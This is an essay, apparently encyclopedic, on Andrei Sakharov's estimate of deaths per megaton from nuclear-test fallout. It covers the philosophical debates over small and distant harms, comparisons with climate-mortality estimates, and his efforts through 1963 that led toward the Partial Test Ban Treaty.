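Derek Parfit developed the idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current running through 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the change any one torturer makes, but together the torturers inflict severe pain. Parfit concluded that each of them acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. Others have tried to explain the wrong without appealing to sets. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that some press of the button must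 make a difference that a victim can feel, so each torturer risks causing it. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that he had not shown that such a press must exist.

Sakharov's argument does not depend on who is right about this, because the carbon-14 from a test gives a few people a whole disease and leaves nearly everyone else unharmed. The exception is premature aging, which he seems to have counted as a small loss to everybody, much like the beans. Parfit treated the neglect of small chances as a separate mistake. In his example, each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If the reactor has 1,000 such parts and engineers ignore chances that small, they should expect a catastrophe about every three years.

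The same reasoning applies more strongly to a bomb test. The risk to each person is negligible, but whoever orders a one-megaton test is practically certain to harm someone if Sakharov's coefficient is even roughly right. At his rate of 10,000 victims per megaton, the expected number of victims reaches one at a yield of 100 tons of TNT, less than a hundredth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

An act with thousands of expected victims isn't always a grave wrong. A vaccine that kills one child in a million will kill about 100 children if doctors give it to 100 million, but the doctors do nothing wrong if the disease would have killed many more, because each child was better off taking the risk. Some philosophers judge an act by the strongest complaint that any one person could make beforehand. A risk of 1 in 600 million gives a person only a very weak complaint, and almost any benefit to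 that person would outweigh it. I find this view hard to accept as a general rule, since it would permit any number of deaths if the risk was spread over enough people. But even on this view, a test must bring some benefit to the people who bear the risk. The number of deaths matters a great deal, but whether the test is wrong also depends on whether Sakharov was right that the victims gain nothing.

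### Victims thousands of years away

Sakharov refused to give distant victims less weight. In a passage that the American Institute of Physics quotes, he wrote that only "an extreme lack of imagination" lets people ignore suffering they cannot see, and that a scientist's conscience must not distinguish between contemporaries and future generations. In the same issue as Sakharov's paper, Leipunskii took the same position in a hostile review of Teller and Latter's book. According to von Hippel, Leipunskii argued for concern about "illness of the twentieth generation".

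Economists commonly do the opposite and discount the future, counting a harm for a little less with each year of delay. If the discount rate is r per year and the harm follows Sakharov's curve, the 6,600 victims of carbon-14 shrink to

6,600 × (1/8,000) / (1/8,000 + r).

Discounted at 1 percent a year, the carbon-14 victims count for about as much as 80 victims today, and at 3 percent for fewer than 30. These figures would be several times larger if the harm came sooner, as UNSCEAR estimates. The 3,300 victims of strontium and cesium fall ill within two generations, so at 1 percent they keep most of their weight. Discounting therefore restores the case for the clean bomb, which would spare the early victims and harm mainly the late ones.

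Whether to discount depends on the reason. People in the future may be richer, which makes an extra dollar worth less to them but doesn't make leukemia any less bad. Caring less about people because they live later is harder to defend. The Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that this practice comes from "weakness of the imagination", much like Sakharov's complaint. A better reason is that humanity may not last. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government used a rate of 0.1 percent a year to allow for extinction. Even this rate cuts the 6,600 to about 730, because Sakharov's count covers many thousands of years.

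Medicine could also reduce the number of victims. Teller and Latter argued that an inherited condition that doctors can correct with drugs or surgery is "no longer effectively a disease", and that the world would change beyond recognition long before mutations could affect the human species. If doctors could prevent or cure all the relevant diseases 500 years after a test, only about 400 of the 6,600 carbon-14 victims would ever suffer. This is a serious objection to the number but a weaker defense of testing, because it leaves later generations to find and pay for the cures, which would come too late for most victims of strontium and cesium.

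Sakharov assumed a future population of 30 billion, which von Hippel thought implausibly large. With 10 billion, the estimate of 6,600 victims would fall to 2,200, but the risk to each person would be the same. A larger population means more people harmed but also more people unharmed, so the number of victims measures the total harm a test does, not how bad life will be for later generations.

Parfit raised another difficulty elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. One of his examples is a community that buries nuclear waste, which escapes centuries later and kills thousands of people. Those people cannot say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. The same may be true of carbon-14's distant victims.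 Parfit thought such a choice was just as bad as one that harmed people who would have existed anyway. If he was right, these deaths still belong in Sakharov's count, but his word "crime" fits them less easily, since a crime usually leaves someone worse off.

### What the tests were for

Sakharov estimated only the harm from testing. Teller and Latter argued that the tests also prevented deaths. They described nuclear weapons as a counterthreat against attack and wanted small, precise ones that could stop an invading army without destroying cities. They also wanted clean ones, because fallout from a war would be far more dangerous than fallout from tests. If the United States stopped testing before it had developed such weapons, they wrote, it would "unnecessarily kill a great number of noncombatants" in a future war. Some people thought it wrong to endanger any human life. Teller and Latter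 replied that working toward a better life for everyone was more humane.

At Sakharov's rate, ten megatons of tests would have about 100,000 victims. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, tests that lowered the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points would save as many people, on average, as they harmed. If they raised it by the same amount, they would do twice the harm that Sakharov calculated. Nobody in 1958 could measure a change that small, or even show whether the tests raised or lowered the risk.

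Sakharov believed, by contrast, that ending tests would make nuclear war less likely. He wrote that it would directly save hundreds of thousands of lives, but that easing international tension and reducing the danger of nuclear war would be even more important. Both sides thought the effect on war mattered more than fallout, and neither offered much evidence of how large that effect would be.

Fallout is still a reason to choose one kind of test over another. Teller and Latter themselves wrote that deep underground tests would eliminate it. Anyone defending an open-air test therefore has to show that it has military value an underground test would lack, and that this extra value is worth the extra victims. That case is much harder to make than the case that testing supports deterrence, especially to people in neutral countries who never asked for the protection.

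### Deaths per ton of carbon dioxide

Campaigners still count the victims of testing in this way. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization, attributes at least four million premature deaths to tests between 1945 and 2017, according to Firstpost's *Decades of nuclear tests linked to 4 mn premature deaths globally*. That is more than the 0.75 to 3 million fatal cancers calculated from the United Nations doses and the American risk figures, but it also includes deaths from other illnesses.

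Writers on climate change have made similar calculations for greenhouse gases, which also do slight harm to many people over a long time. John Nolt (2011), in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions are about one two-billionth of the relevant total. If climate change seriously harms or kills two to four billion people over the coming centuries, the average American's share of the harm is equivalent to seriously harming or killing one or two people.

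Ronald Sandler objected in *Beware of Averages* (2011) that dividing a total by the number of contributors does not show what any one of them causes. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had already denied, in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), that going for a single drive for pleasure harms anybody. Sandler's objection is stronger against Nolt than against Sakharov. If radiation harm is proportional to dose, each megaton adds the same number of victims however many came before, whereas the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide depends on how warm the world already is.

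In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler used a model of the climate and the economy, rather than simple division, to estimate how many deaths an additional ton of carbon dioxide would cause. He estimated that, on a high-emissions path, every 4,434 tons emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death. That is about as much as 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. The estimate covers only temperature-related deaths and depends heavily on the assumed path. The baseline leads to about 4°C of warming by 2100, and with strong cuts in emissions, the number of deaths per ton is roughly half as large. Bressler's low estimate is below zero, which would mean that an extra ton prevents more deaths than it causes.

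Bressler also stopped counting in 2100, which avoids most of the guesswork about populations and cures in the distant future. If Sakharov had used the same cutoff, his curve would have given about 120 carbon-14 victims per megaton instead of 6,600.

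## Soviet reception and the part the estimate played in the test ban

Sakharov's argument against nuclear testing applied to his own government as much as to the American one, yet the Soviet leadership helped him publish it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who headed the Soviet nuclear weapons program, asked him to write about the harm from testing, and Khrushchev approved what he wrote.

Accounts disagree on when Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write. According to the American Institute of Physics, he asked in 1957 for an article against the American clean bomb. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online biography, says he asked in the spring of 1958 for two articles, one for scientists and one for general readers, after Khrushchev announced on 31 March that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. Sakharov's memoirs, quoted on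 sakharov.space, date the scientific paper to 1957. That date seems more likely for that paper, because Leipunskii had already thanked Sakharov in December 1957 for discussing the subject. Kurchatov may have asked for the popular version separately, once the halt in testing had made it useful.

It is also unclear which article Khrushchev approved. The online biography names the popular one, but other accounts of Sakharov's life name the scientific paper in the specialist journal Atomic Energy. The popular article was ready in May 1958 and appeared that summer, in several languages, in Soviet Union Today, a magazine for readers abroad. Nobody published it for Soviet readers, though they could find the scientific paper.

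### An honest number that suited Khrushchev

The timing favored the Soviet side, although the calculation itself was neutral, since a Soviet megaton makes as much carbon-14 as an American one. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests when it announced its halt, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific. Eisenhower called the halt a gimmick. But while it lasted, every new megaton would come from American or British tests, and anyone could estimate the deaths by applying Sakharov's figure of 10,000 victims per megaton. The paper also undercut the American promise of clean bombs, which had been Kurchatov's original aim.

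This advantage did not last. According to von Hippel, Soviet tests from 1958 to 1962 totaled 236 megatons, while American, British and French tests together totaled 77. At Sakharov's rate, that is about 2.4 million victims from the Soviet tests and fewer than 800,000 from the others.

The articles had little effect as propaganda. The US government was translating Atomic Energy into English, but von Hippel notes that the paper got no public attention in the West. Soviet secrecy prevented anyone from telling foreign readers that Sakharov designed hydrogen bombs, which would have made his warning about fallout news. In *Sakharov and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1981), an American scientist who had worked on test-ban policy in those years recalled that he and his colleagues "had no idea who Sakharov was". He thought they would have done a much better job if they had known.

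People also worried more about other kinds of fallout, such as strontium-90, than about carbon-14. Strontium-90 does not occur in nature, so any amount of it plainly came from nuclear explosions, and researchers were finding it in children's baby teeth. The tests added only slightly to the carbon-14 that occurs naturally. When Pauling published his own carbon-14 estimate a few months after Sakharov, he already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry and a large following.

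### The attempt to stop the tests of 1958

The United States and Britain answered Khrushchev's halt by offering talks, but went ahead with their planned tests. Khrushchev then ordered his scientists to get ready to resume testing. Sakharov thought such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union. He also had his estimate in mind. In a page of his memoirs that appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), he described his fear that a ban might be put off for several years, which would mean tens or perhaps hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere and hundreds of thousands or millions of casualties. He wrote that the number was still "colossal" even if his estimates were on the high side.

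He drew up five proposals:

1. Hold off testing for at least twelve months after Khrushchev's announcement, since the Western powers had said that they required no longer than that.
2. Change the designs of the bombs awaiting tests so that the military could deploy them untested.
3. Give up the rule that no device could enter service without a test.
4. Invest heavily in computers and new methods of calculation.
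5. Develop experiments that imitate parts of a weapon's operation without a full explosion.

Sakharov proposed methods that would let the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons without creating more fallout. American laboratories later came to rely on similar methods to maintain their warheads without testing them.

In September 1958 Sakharov took the proposals to Kurchatov, the one official he thought might both sympathize and have some influence on Khrushchev. They talked for about an hour at Kurchatov's cottage. Kurchatov agreed with most of what he heard and, although he was ill and his doctors had restricted his work, went to see Khrushchev, who was on vacation in Yalta. Khrushchev rejected the proposals. Sakharov never learned the details of the conversation, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and no longer trusted Kurchatov, who died a year and a half later. The Soviet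 Union resumed testing on 30 September.

Sakharov's appeal to Khrushchev through Kurchatov is one of only two of his efforts to influence policy before 1963 in which the estimate was clearly his reason for acting. It is unclear whether Khrushchev ever heard the number, since nobody recorded what Kurchatov told him. Sakharov expected the new tests to prevent a pause, but by November all three powers had finished their planned series and stopped for almost three years. His guess about the scale of later testing was good. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States exploded 264 megatons, which at his rate would mean 2.6 million victims.

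### The note of July 1961

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them, without asking for their opinion, that tests would resume that fall. The American Institute of Physics describes Sakharov as the only person there who openly objected.

During the meeting Sakharov passed Khrushchev a short note. In it he argued that new tests would give the United States a chance to improve its weapons, and asked whether the tests would do irreparable harm to the test-ban talks, to disarmament and to world peace. He did not mention the victims of fallout. Presumably he chose the arguments he thought would matter most to a head of government.

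At dinner afterward, Khrushchev talked about the note for half an hour or more, growing red in the face. He said that Sakharov had gone beyond science into politics and should leave politics to the specialists, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The note's political arguments had made this reply easy. A count of victims would at least have been a scientific matter, though after the failure in Yalta there is little reason to think it would have changed Khrushchev's mind.

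### The Tsar Bomba

Sakharov obeyed the order, and over the next four months he managed the design of the largest bomb ever exploded. The bomb, later called the Tsar Bomba, went off over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961. Its design yield was 100 megatons, but Sakharov halved it by replacing the bomb's uranium-238 with lead. Wellerstein (2021) explains in *An unearthly spectacle* that most hydrogen bombs get at least half their energy from fission in their uranium-238. The altered bomb yielded about 50 megatons, only 3 percent of it from fission.

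By the fission measure this was one of the cleanest bombs in history, and the title of a secret Soviet film about the test called it "a clean hydrogen bomb". But at Sakharov's own rate of 6,600 victims per megaton from carbon-14, its toll comes to

50 × 6,600 = 330,000 victims.

The editors of the 1990 reprint of Sakharov's paper put the yield at 58 megatons, which raises the estimate to about 380,000 deaths. The bomb also released almost two megatons' worth of fission products, but these would add only a few percent to the total. By the modern risk figures given earlier, 50 megatons would cause about 150,000 deaths from carbon-14.

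At Sakharov's overall rate of 10,000 victims per megaton, the full 100-megaton version, with its uranium, would have harmed about a million people. By his own count, he spared roughly two-thirds of them, but he still went ahead with a test that would harm roughly a third of a million.

Sakharov explained that a record-breaking bomb might make further tests unnecessary. He wanted to "squeeze everything out" of the 1961 series so that it would be the last. The test would have been a reasonable trade if it had prevented even one later series of the same size. But the Soviet Union tested heavily again in 1962, and Wellerstein found that the bomb revived American interest in giant weapons. In March 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, set a formal requirement for the highest-yield bomb that a B-52 could carry.

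Sakharov then worried that the bomb had no military use, because a bomber carrying it would be easy to shoot down. He thought of putting it in a giant torpedo that a submarine would fire at an enemy port. A nuclear engine would drive the torpedo by turning water into steam. When he described the idea to Rear Admiral Fomin, the admiral was shocked and told him that sailors were used to fighting armed opponents in open battle. Sakharov felt ashamed and never raised the idea with anyone else. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* notes that the story comes only from his memoirs, and that Stalin had endorsed a similar torpedo in 1952. The Institute considers the story better evidence of Sakharov's conscience than of Soviet weapons plans.

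### The duplicate test of September 1962

By the fall of 1962 two rival laboratories, Sakharov's own Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 in the Urals, had produced very similar hydrogen bombs with the same calculated yield. The government planned to test both before choosing one. Sakharov thought the second test would double the number of victims for no good reason.

Sakharov first appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the weapons program, who refused to cancel either test. He then proposed to Evgeny Zababakhin, the head of the rival laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, that Sakharov's own laboratory give up its test. Chelyabinsk-70 tested its device on 25 September, and the yield was as calculated, but the ministry still scheduled the second test. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to protest, but Slavsky secretly moved the explosion forward by several hours, and it took place on 27 September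 before Sakharov could do more. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He later called it the most terrible lesson of his life that "you can't sit on two chairs at once", and he decided to devote himself to ending tests that harmed people.

The second test was not quite as pointless as Sakharov thought. The Chelyabinsk bomb turned out to be somewhat heavier, a real drawback in a missile warhead, so the military had a reason to want the lighter one tested too. But this gain was small compared with the estimated thousands of victims per megaton. If the estimate had influenced the people who made the decision, it should have done so here, where they would have lost so little by canceling a test.

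### Why he stayed

People often hold Sakharov up as a model of the responsible scientist, but his weapons work makes it harder to see him that way. Three years after publishing his estimate that clean bombs harm thousands of people per megaton, he helped build the largest one, the Tsar Bomba. He also looked for a way to destroy ports with a nuclear torpedo, even though he regarded atmospheric testing as no different from secretly putting disease germs into a city's water supply.

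His position was more consistent than it sounds. On his assumptions, tests were certain to kill people, while the torpedo would kill people only if a war broke out, and he believed that Soviet weapons made war less likely. In his memoirs he recalled feeling that his work was crucial to preserving the balance between the two sides. He also trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes and freed many of Stalin's prisoners. According to the American Institute of Physics, he trusted Khrushchev too much.

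After 1963 Sakharov gave a further reason for staying at the weapons laboratory. He believed his presence there "could at some crisis point be decisively important". This is a convenient belief for anyone who doesn't want to resign, and his record up to then gave it only modest support. He had failed in 1958, 1961 and 1962. But an outsider could not have telephoned Khrushchev or cut the yield of the Tsar Bomba in half. Up to 1963, Sakharov had estimated the harm his work was doing but had not refused to continue it. He stayed until 1968, when the authorities removed him from secret work.

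### Who brought about the treaty

Most of Sakharov's colleagues thought the tests were practically safe, according to the American Institute of Physics, and he wrote that his associates did not share his views in the 1950s. But Kurchatov had backed him, and 219 Soviet scientists signed Pauling's petition against testing. By the early 1960s he also had an ally in his own department, Viktor Adamsky, a physicist who had worked on the Tsar Bomba. In the essay *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, where his name is spelled Adamskii, Adamsky later described how he and his colleagues worried about the medical dangers of fallout and tried to influence the leadership.

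By early 1963 the test-ban talks were stuck on inspections. Instruments in other countries can detect explosions in the air, but a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow each year. That spring Adamsky suggested to Sakharov that the Soviet Union propose a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This would end the fallout and avoid the argument over inspections. Adamsky wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly.

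On 2 July Khrushchev offered such a ban. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

Some accounts give Sakharov most of the credit for the test ban. According to Sakharov.space, a breakthrough became possible "only after" he convinced Khrushchev, and the American scientist writing in 1981 called his role "major, perhaps crucial". Sakharov himself more modestly said he was proud of his contribution.

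The diplomatic record makes the stronger claim doubtful. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev turned it down. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961, and their governments put forward a draft treaty in August 1962. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, Khrushchev was accepting a position that the Western powers had long favored. On 13 June, almost three weeks before Khrushchev's offer, American officials discussed a partial ban as one of the main subjects for negotiation in Moscow, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

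So Adamsky's idea was not new to Khrushchev, but he and Sakharov could add the assurance that the people who built Soviet bombs would accept it. That may have mattered to Khrushchev, who had refused the same offer several times, but nobody knows whether he read the memorandum. The evidence for its influence comes mainly from the two men who promoted it. Von Hippel writes that the leadership listened this time, but he cites Sakharov's memoirs.

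Khrushchev had other reasons to change his mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and both governments wanted to reduce the danger. The Soviet Union had also just completed its largest series of tests, so it would give up less by accepting a ban than it would have two years earlier. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, examines another private go-between, Cousins, an American magazine editor who met Khrushchev and carried messages between him and Kennedy.

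Public protest also added to the pressure for a test ban. Pauling's petition had more than 9,000 signatures from 43 countries, and he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963 for his campaign. The National Security Archive, which has published American documents on the negotiations, lists world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons program and the spread of nuclear weapons among the concerns behind the American position. These concerns help explain why Washington wanted a treaty, but they do not explain why Khrushchev accepted terms in 1963 that he had previously rejected.

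Sakharov and Adamsky probably made it somewhat easier for Khrushchev to agree to the treaty, which might well have come without them. The estimate mattered mostly because it gave Sakharov a reason to keep trying after three failures. There is no sign that the figure of 10,000 victims per megaton persuaded anyone in the Kremlin.

After the treaty, the three powers moved their tests underground, and France and China, which did not sign, exploded another 31 megatons in the atmosphere by 1980. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons again, but his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By then, only North Korea had announced carrying out a nuclear explosion since 1998.

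Sakharov wrote that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and possibly millions. If the Soviet Union and the United States had kept testing at their average rate for 1961 and 1962, they would have exploded 132 megatons a year. Each year of testing would have produced 1.3 million victims at Sakharov's rate, or about 450,000 deaths at the modern rate of 3,400 per megaton. Nobody knows how long the testing would have continued, but even on the lower figure, preventing a single year of it would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.
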